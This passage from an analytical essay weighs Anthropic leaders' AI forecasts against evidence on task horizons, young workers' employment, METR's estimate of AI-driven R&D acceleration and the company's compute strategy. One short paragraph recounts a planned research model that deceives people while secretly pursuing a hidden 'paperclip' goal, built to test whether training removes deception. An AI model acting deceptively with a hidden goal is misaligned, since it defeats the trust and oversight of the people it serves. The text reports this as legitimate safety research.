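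The length of tasks is a better test for 2027, because Anthropic has made a forecast about it. It expects AI to become capable in 2027 of tasks that take a skilled person weeks. If horizons double every $d$ months, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

If the time horizon doubles every four months from METR's 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as in the older trend, it will reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks. If the best model at the end of 2027 can't complete 128-hour tasks half the time, progress will have been slower than even the older trend, and the main evidence for Amodei's short timeline will no longer hold. Testing this requires METR or someone else to build tasks that long, which is expensive because skilled people also have to complete them to establish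 how long they take.

It would also count against him if a repeat of the Kirgis study, with 20 papers instead of two, still ended with the original authors rejecting most of the results. So would a new ARC-style test that ordinary people find easy and nearly all the best models of late 2027 fail. A larger version of the biology trial with current models would help to settle whether the 2023 warning was right. If beginners with unprotected models still did barely better than beginners with YouTube, he would have been wrong about when models could supply the missing knowledge.

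A deliberate slowdown would undermine all these tests. In 2023 Amodei said that safety limits were the main thing that could delay the conversational ability he had forecast, and he now wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed limit would delay automated AI research by only about two months, so it couldn't explain a miss of several years. A much stricter limit could, but Amodei would then need to say how much later he expects powerful AI before the original date passes.

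## Do employment data show the predicted job losses?

Amodei's May 2025 forecast covers the period to May 2030, but if he is right, some job losses should already be visible. The overall figures show no such losses. In the autumn of 2025, Jacobs's *New research from Yale* compared the US unemployment rate of 4.3 percent with Amodei's forecast of 10–20 percent, and by June 2026 the rate had fallen to 4.2 percent. The figures for young people in office work are worse, and economists disagree about whether AI is to blame.

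### The payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed the same firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up, and split them into five groups. Software developers are near the top of the ranking and construction workers near the bottom.

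Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it rose by about 4 percent, so the economists find no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall in exposed jobs, compared with keeping pace, is

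$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 19\%$$

More than half of this gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs and the rest from growth in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Some people may also be counted twice, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a warehouse job instead lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others.

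The gap was still growing in July 2025, when it reached 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Base pay has hardly changed for anyone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, but not in those where it mostly helps, and the effect of automation shrinks steadily with age. They consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline.

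Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) found that in the fifth of state-industry combinations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22–24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. According to a business guide by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's own economists found in a March 2026 study that people aged 22–25 were 14 percent less likely to find work in exposed jobs, a result they called only marginally significant, and that there was no significant difference in unemployment.

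The 19 percent probably overstates the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP records. The gap was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. The decline looks real in the industries Amodei warned about.

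### Interest rates, schooling and the end of a boom

Interest rates were also rising around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began increasing them in March 2022, making it more expensive for companies to grow, and economists at Google blamed this for the decline, according to Fortune (2026). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrows only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. The stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't just the result of technology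 companies cutting back after hiring too many people.

From 2018–19 to the middle of 2020, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below where it started. That gain had already disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so its reversal doesn't explain what happened afterwards. But the relative decline began more than two years before ChatGPT, so something other than language models started it.

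Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and Conversable Economist (2026) lists the loss of learning and social skills during the pandemic among three broad explanations for graduates' difficulties. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap drops from about 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. They note that adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Both readings are plausible, and the cautious conclusion is that the true effect of exposure lies somewhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

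### Remote work

The best-supported rival explanation is remote work. New employees learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder when everyone is at home, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, and measured the share of new hires that went to junior workers. When they considered AI exposure alone, that share fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025 for a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations). Exposure to remote work alone gave about the same result. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

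The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both influence many of the same jobs. Work that consists of handling text on a screen is easy to do from home and is also the kind language models do best. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for remote work and AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied this method as closely as they could with the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They suspect the two studies' results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler take their hiring records mostly from LinkedIn profiles and identify junior workers by job title and career history. The ADP records show who was on the payroll, but they cover only one company's customers in one country. The disagreement is unresolved, and Lambert and Schindler stress that their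 results stop in 2025 and don't rule out a strong effect of AI.

Other evidence, of mixed quality, also links the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that 64 percent of the rise since 2019 is due to remote work.

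The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from his newsletter Forked Lightning, that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employ America notes that in September 2023 only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. The immediate drop in hiring that Tucker reports is therefore a little suspicious, since hardly any employers could have replaced beginners with AI so quickly, although some may have stopped hiring in anticipation. In February 2026 the Stanford team accepted that AI's effects might have begun as late as 2024, Good Morning America reports.

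The early part of the decline is weak evidence for Amodei's forecast. The widening since 2024 is much stronger evidence, because firms were adopting AI quickly then and the decline was concentrated where AI replaces work.

### The graduates of 2026

If employers had stopped hiring beginners on a large scale, new graduates should have had great difficulty finding work in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group was 7.3 percent in June, July and August 2026, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). In the previous four summers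 it ranged from 6.3 percent in 2022 to 7.8 percent in 2024.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official unemployment rate leaves out. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still hadn't risen significantly. Recent graduates also hadn't fared significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was common.

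They compared summers because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. Ignoring this can make a normal seasonal rise look like a crisis. Jacobs, for example, reports that unemployment among graduates aged 20–24 rose from 4.4 percent in April 2025 to 9.3 percent in August. Even after allowing for the season, young graduates are doing badly. In June 2026 the rate for graduates aged 22–27 was 5.7 percent, against 4.1 percent for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment is also rising among young people without degrees, who mostly do work less exposed to AI.

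Fairlie and Wu's result contradicts the payroll study less than headlines suggested. Payroll records count jobs, whereas unemployment also depends on how many people want jobs and what other work they can find. The household survey also interviews far fewer people than ADP covers, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu say 2026 may be the first year enough firms used AI for any effect to show, and graduates of 2027 and later could do worse.

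According to Jacobs, the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared in October 2025 how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. They found that it wasn't changing unusually fast. This comparison is a good test for a sudden upheaval across the economy, but it would barely show a change that affected mostly people under 26.

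### Fewer hires without layoffs

Employers can shrink their junior staff without dismissing anyone, because juniors leave or win promotion all the time. If a share $s$ of them moves on each year and the company hires $H$ new ones, their number after $n$ years is

$$E_n = \frac{H}{s} + \left(E_0 - \frac{H}{s}\right)(1-s)^n$$

Suppose a company has 100 juniors and 30% of its juniors move on each year. If it hires 30 a year, the number stays at 100. If it hires only 20 a year, it has 90 juniors after one year, 83 after two and 78 after three. It has then lost more than a fifth of its entry-level posts without laying anyone off or announcing any cuts.

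The ADP records show this pattern. Since 2022, departures and dismissals have fallen among young workers, at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. The gap comes from hiring. (There is one exception to the calm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.)

Unemployment may not rise even then, because the official rate leaves out people who stop looking for work or return to university, and counts those who take jobs that don't need a degree as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the New York Fed's underemployment rate for recent graduates, which measures this last group, was 42 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

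The group is also small. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so these jobs are at most 5.7 percent of the total. An 11 percent fall in them removes about 0.6 percent of all jobs. Even if none of those people found other work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.6 points, which ordinary changes in the economy could hide.

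If all of these young people lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4.2 percent to at most 9.9 percent. For it to reach 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast, AI would have to start replacing people in their thirties and forties too.

### Can firms already replace people?

Companies have to use AI and benefit from it before they can do without staff. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is quick growth, but most firms still don't use it. Large companies are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share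 of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 percent, but that developers released only 30 percent more software and users didn't download correspondingly more of it, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers. These findings weigh against expectations of fast economic growth from AI. They are weaker evidence about jobs, because a company with a fixed amount of work can use the extra coding capacity to hire fewer programmers instead of releasing more software.

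For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, and of beginners significantly more. Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned managers to read about either standardised work or work requiring judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of a new junior employee for work requiring judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. So beginners may keep their jobs if employers give them harder work, though someone would have to train them for it. However, surveys of intentions are a poor guide to what companies do. In autumn 2025, American employers planned to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6 percent more,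 according to figures in *The Capability Transfer*.

Job advertisements don't clearly support the forecast either. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies in which advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT was released, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. Advertisements have also become less reliable evidence, because AI makes them so easy to write that employers may post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

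### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The payroll records fit Amodei's expectation that AI would affect beginners first, and the sequence Axios described, in which employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off. They fit the scale of his forecast much less well. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by 11 percent, not by half, and neither unemployment nor older workers' jobs show the damage he described.

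Most of the gap also existed before he could have predicted it, since it was already 15 percent in July 2025, two months after his interview. Only the last 4 points count as a successful forecast. If AI had not yet affected the labour market by then, as he said at Davos, something else caused most of the gap; otherwise, he was partly describing a decline that had already happened.

The gap grew by those 4 points in 11 months. At that pace, it would reach about 28 percent in mid-2028 and 36 percent in May 2030. To reach 50 percent by May 2030, it would have to grow nearly twice as fast. The gap is a rough proxy for the share of entry-level office jobs lost, but it is the best regular measure available. The next table assumes steady progress from mid-2026 to the figures in the forecast.

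| Measure | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028, if on course | May 2030, if he is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.2% | About 7% | At least 10% |
| Gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 | 19% | About 35% | About 50% |
| Gap for exposed workers over 30 | Nothing comparable | Clearly visible | Large |

The forecast could still come true even if the 2028 figures aren't met, since AI could improve and spread faster after that. But if unemployment were still below 5 percent in mid-2028, it would have to rise by more than 5 points in under two years to reach 10 percent. The United States has seen rises like that in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, but not because of a new technology.

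A recession could also make the forecast look true. If unemployment reached 10 percent because builders and factory workers lost their jobs, that would not support Amodei's forecast. The losses would have to be concentrated in office jobs exposed to AI, especially those where AI does the work instead of helping with it. If governments had slowed AI down or paid companies to keep staff, Amodei could also fairly say that his condition of "without intervention" no longer held.

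If unemployment is below 6 percent in May 2030 without such measures, Amodei's forecast of 10–20 percent will have failed, even if the gap for young workers has reached 36 percent, showing that he was right about who would suffer first.

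## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI is speeding up research anywhere, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. For a long time, outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own figures. METR, an evaluation group, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thinks most of the extra speed comes from AI.

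Some figures from inside the company are much larger. Staff say their best model makes them about 12 times as productive, and on one test Claude rewrites code so that it runs 52 times as fast. These numbers could all be right, because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | More than 80% of merged lines, May 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
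| Share of research work that AI leads | 26%, August 2026 | How much faster that work goes |
| Gain on one task | 52 times, April 2026 | The rest of the project |
| Speed-up of overall progress | About 2 times, October 2026 | How much of it AI caused |

### How a large gain becomes a small one

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Researchers spend 40 hours writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run and 30 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI writes the code 50 times as fast, the 40 hours shrink to less than one, but the project still takes about 61 hours, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to cut the other 60 hours to about 49.

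Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. A reader of his analysis described a simple case in which engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that AI has also taken over much of the other work, or that a lot of the new code needs little thought. Only the first would be much of a gain in research. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

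### The R&D Automation Index

The 26 percent figure comes from a prototype index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's own models rate the company's AI research using work records such as Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

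Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

The method could exaggerate the rise, since models are judging work that models did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the problems Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method for producing comparable figures at other companies. Staff may also write more on Slack about an agent that did something impressive than about one that wasted their time.

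Even at face value, the index doesn't imply that progress has doubled. If the work Claude leads took no time and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to make the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast too. This fits with Anthropic's researchers telling METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through work that AI does entirely alone.

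OpenAI describes a similar stage. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It wants a full AI researcher by March 2028. That is a much bigger step than the name suggests, because an intern doesn't choose the research programme.

### Tests of single tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

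Anthropic warns against reading this as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how much waste the original code contains. Experts have already worked hard on the code that trains Claude, so there is probably far less waste left to remove. The models can still be compared with each other, since they all start from the same code.

An Anthropic experiment in April showed the same difficulty on a research problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it contributed much less to AI research than the 97 percent figure suggests.

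Anthropic has also tried to measure the research judgement of its models, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models everything up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

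Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models had the better idea only about 20 percent of the time. If a researcher makes a bad choice one time in five, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 29 percent of the time overall. That makes it useful to consult, but a team that let it make every decision would do worse.

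### What the staff think

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, in informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model put the gain at around 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

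METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a staff survey that an earlier Anthropic risk report relied on. It criticised the survey's size, wording and framing, and pointed out that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Still, answers to the same kind of question were much higher in October than in March, which is at least consistent with AI becoming more useful.

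### METR's estimate

METR had far better evidence than surveys. Its assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

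The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only statistical uncertainty. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR sees two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look more sudden than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

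METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

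The measure itself may also be unreliable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. METR also says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. A company could double the speed at which it raises test scores while speeding up much less at making models that do research well.

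Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own. His reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement about material that even METR found hard to interpret.

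### The company's own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't cross this threshold and wasn't close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Its estimates then rose quickly. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae. METR's figure is higher, partly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

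METR thinks Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

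The dispute is partly about what counts as "dramatic". If it means a doubling caused by AI alone, METR's central figures fall slightly short, since they imply about 1.8 times. But METR's range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3 times, extends well below and well above a doubling.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A company that works twice as fast because of AI gets one large benefit. Whether more follow depends on how much a further rise in the staff's output would add to the pace of progress. A simple formula, of a kind economists often use for production, connects the two:

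$$s = m^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is how many times more research work the staff get through with AI, $s$ is how many times faster the models improve as a result, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly progress depends on that work rather than on computing power. If $\alpha$ were 1, doubling the work would double the pace, while if it were 0, extra work would have no effect because computing power alone would set the pace.

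Taking the staff's figure of 12 for $m$ and 1.8 for $s$ gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.24, so the next doubling of staff output would raise the pace by only about 18 percent. If employees exaggerate and $m$ is really 4, then $\alpha$ is about 0.42 and the next doubling would raise the pace by about 34 percent. So if staff output has risen less than employees report, the company should expect more from each further doubling.

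In either case, the loop speeds up only if the next improvement needs less than that much extra research. Nobody has published a good measurement of how quickly the problems are getting harder, so the finding that AI research has sped up doesn't show that it will keep speeding up. The data would also fit a single jump to a faster pace that then stays constant for years.

METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

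### Building an independent record

One assessment of one company can't show whether the pace is still rising. An outside group would need to repeat the same tests every six months or so at several companies, with access to data on staff and computing power. It would also need access to unreleased models, because companies use their newest models internally for months before release. The tests would have to be hard enough to keep measuring progress as models improve, which is already a problem for METR's time horizons. Companies would have to agree not to redact the most important numbers, or at least to let a second group check them. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and let embedded evaluators verify it, but rivals would have to do the same for the figures to mean much.

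A company could measure how much AI contributes to the pace of progress by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with the latest model or a year-old one. It could then compare how much each team improved a model with the same computing budget. This would provide better evidence than surveys, but Anthropic has good reason not to do it, since it would slow down half of the projects while it is competing with other companies.

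### What this does to the odds

The measurements support the first part of the leaders' argument. In February 2026 Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20 percent and expected it to snowball. METR's estimate for October is several times larger, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Well-informed outsiders had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who according to thezvi forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

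They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will train its successor without people, which Clark gave a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. That date is 26 months after the end of October 2026. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make about 52 months' worth of progress in that time, or between 34 and 78 across METR's range. Clark's date therefore looks more reachable than it did if steady progress can supply the missing abilities. But if the obstacle is judgement about what to research, a faster rise in test scores may not remove it, and in Anthropic's own comparisons good human decisions still usually beat the model's.

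No work was fully autonomous in August, which also makes January 2027, the early end of Amodei's range, look very unlikely. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, which a single year of data can't establish.

A second METR assessment could help settle the question by the end of 2027. If Anthropic's models were much better by then but still improving at only twice the old pace, the feedback would be weak, and Clark's 60 percent forecast would be hard to defend. Improvement at four or more times the old pace, without faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence for the feedback loop. So would a smaller demonstration of the kind Clark expects first, in which AI chooses the experiments, designs a modest model and trains it as well as a human team could with the same budget.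 If nobody has managed that by the middle of 2028, it would be very surprising if a frontier model did it by the end of the year.

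## Does the company act on what its leaders forecast?

Anthropic's leaders think powerful AI may be only a few years away and could end in catastrophe, yet they run a company racing to build it. They have an argument for doing so, and outsiders can check whether the company's contracts and policies are consistent with it. That became easier in October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before selling shares to the public.

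### The argument for building it anyway

Put as premises, the strategy runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The companies with the best models will have the most influence on how safe it is.
3. It is therefore better if cautious companies are among the leaders.
4. Staying among them takes new models, paying customers and enormous amounts of computing power.
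5. So Anthropic should build powerful AI, sell it, and raise money to build more.

The founders have long argued that safety research needs advanced models. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Hubinger plan a version of Claude that would deceive people. It would have an ordinary public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. That experiment needs a model capable of deception, but a model a year behind the best would probably be good enough for much of this research.

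Influence is a better reason for Anthropic to keep building leading models. Amodei hopes the company's size will help him steer the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, and there is some evidence that it does. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. A small research group without a leading model would probably not have got that response.

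The strategy depends most on its first premise, which is a forecast. If powerful AI were 30 years away, Anthropic would gain little by hurrying. The words "whether or not Anthropic builds it" matter just as much, and they are doubtful, because a strong competitor makes the others hurry too. A simple formula compares the two effects:

$$R_{\text{with}} = R_{\text{without}} \times (1-c)(1+kt)$$

$R$ is the risk of catastrophe before counting Anthropic's effects, and $c$ is the share of it that Anthropic's influence removes. Competition from Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by $t$ years, and each lost year of preparation adds a share $k$ to the risk. Suppose Anthropic's influence removes 10 percent of the risk and each lost year adds 10 percent. Anthropic then lowers the risk overall if it brings powerful AI forward by less than about 13 months. If each lost year adds 50 percent, the limit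 is less than three months.

These numbers are invented, but Amodei's own views suggest that $k$ is high. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that leaves the world with one less year for that work does a lot of harm, however careful it is.

A critic whom Willison (2026) quotes proposes a rule to slow the race down. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for AI research, but would let everyone else do so. The critic accuses Anthropic of choosing "the opposite of the safe path", since it uses its best model to build the next one. Contrary to the critic's claim, the rule wouldn't stop progress, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to overtake it. But the critic identifies a real conflict between staying ahead and slowing down.

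### Why not buy more computing power?

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses might be one to three years away and worth trillions of dollars. Amodei answered that the company could go bankrupt even if he was right about the technology. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Customers also take time to adopt new technology. He thought the trillions might come a year or two after the country of geniuses, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted the delay would be that long.

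Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year when 2026 began. If that continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Suppose that Anthropic had trusted this curve and ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year from the end of 2027. If revenue arrived on time and then stayed level, it would just cover the bill for 2028. If revenue arrived a year late, it would start 2028 at a rate of $100 billion a year and reach $1 trillion only at the end. Total revenue for the year, in billions of dollars, would be

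$$\int_0^1 100 \times 10^{t}\,dt = \frac{900}{\ln 10} \approx 391$$

Anthropic would be $609 billion short. Amodei said that even with $800 billion in revenue, "no hedge on earth" could save the company.

If it ordered $300 billion a year instead, that would support at most $450 billion of revenue under a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel. In that model, about half of a company's computing power serves customers, and every dollar spent on serving them supports three dollars of revenue. The table leaves out salaries and other costs.

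| Order for 2028 | Revenue on time | Left over | Revenue a year late | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Nothing | $391 billion | −$609 billion |
| $300 billion | $450 billion | $150 billion | $308 billion | $8 billion |

Amodei said that a smaller order of computing power would make Anthropic turn away more than half of its customers if everything went well, but would let the company survive if it didn't. He accepted some risk of having too little, and said that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

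Patel objected that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on computing power would achieve substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion, and Amodei said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel said Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to see AI revenue not reaching trillions before 2030.

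Amodei's caution does fit his 50/50 odds on a country of geniuses within one to three years, since nobody should risk a company on even odds. It fits less well with his "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years. He is buying as though he thinks a delay of a year or more is quite likely.

### What Anthropic has signed

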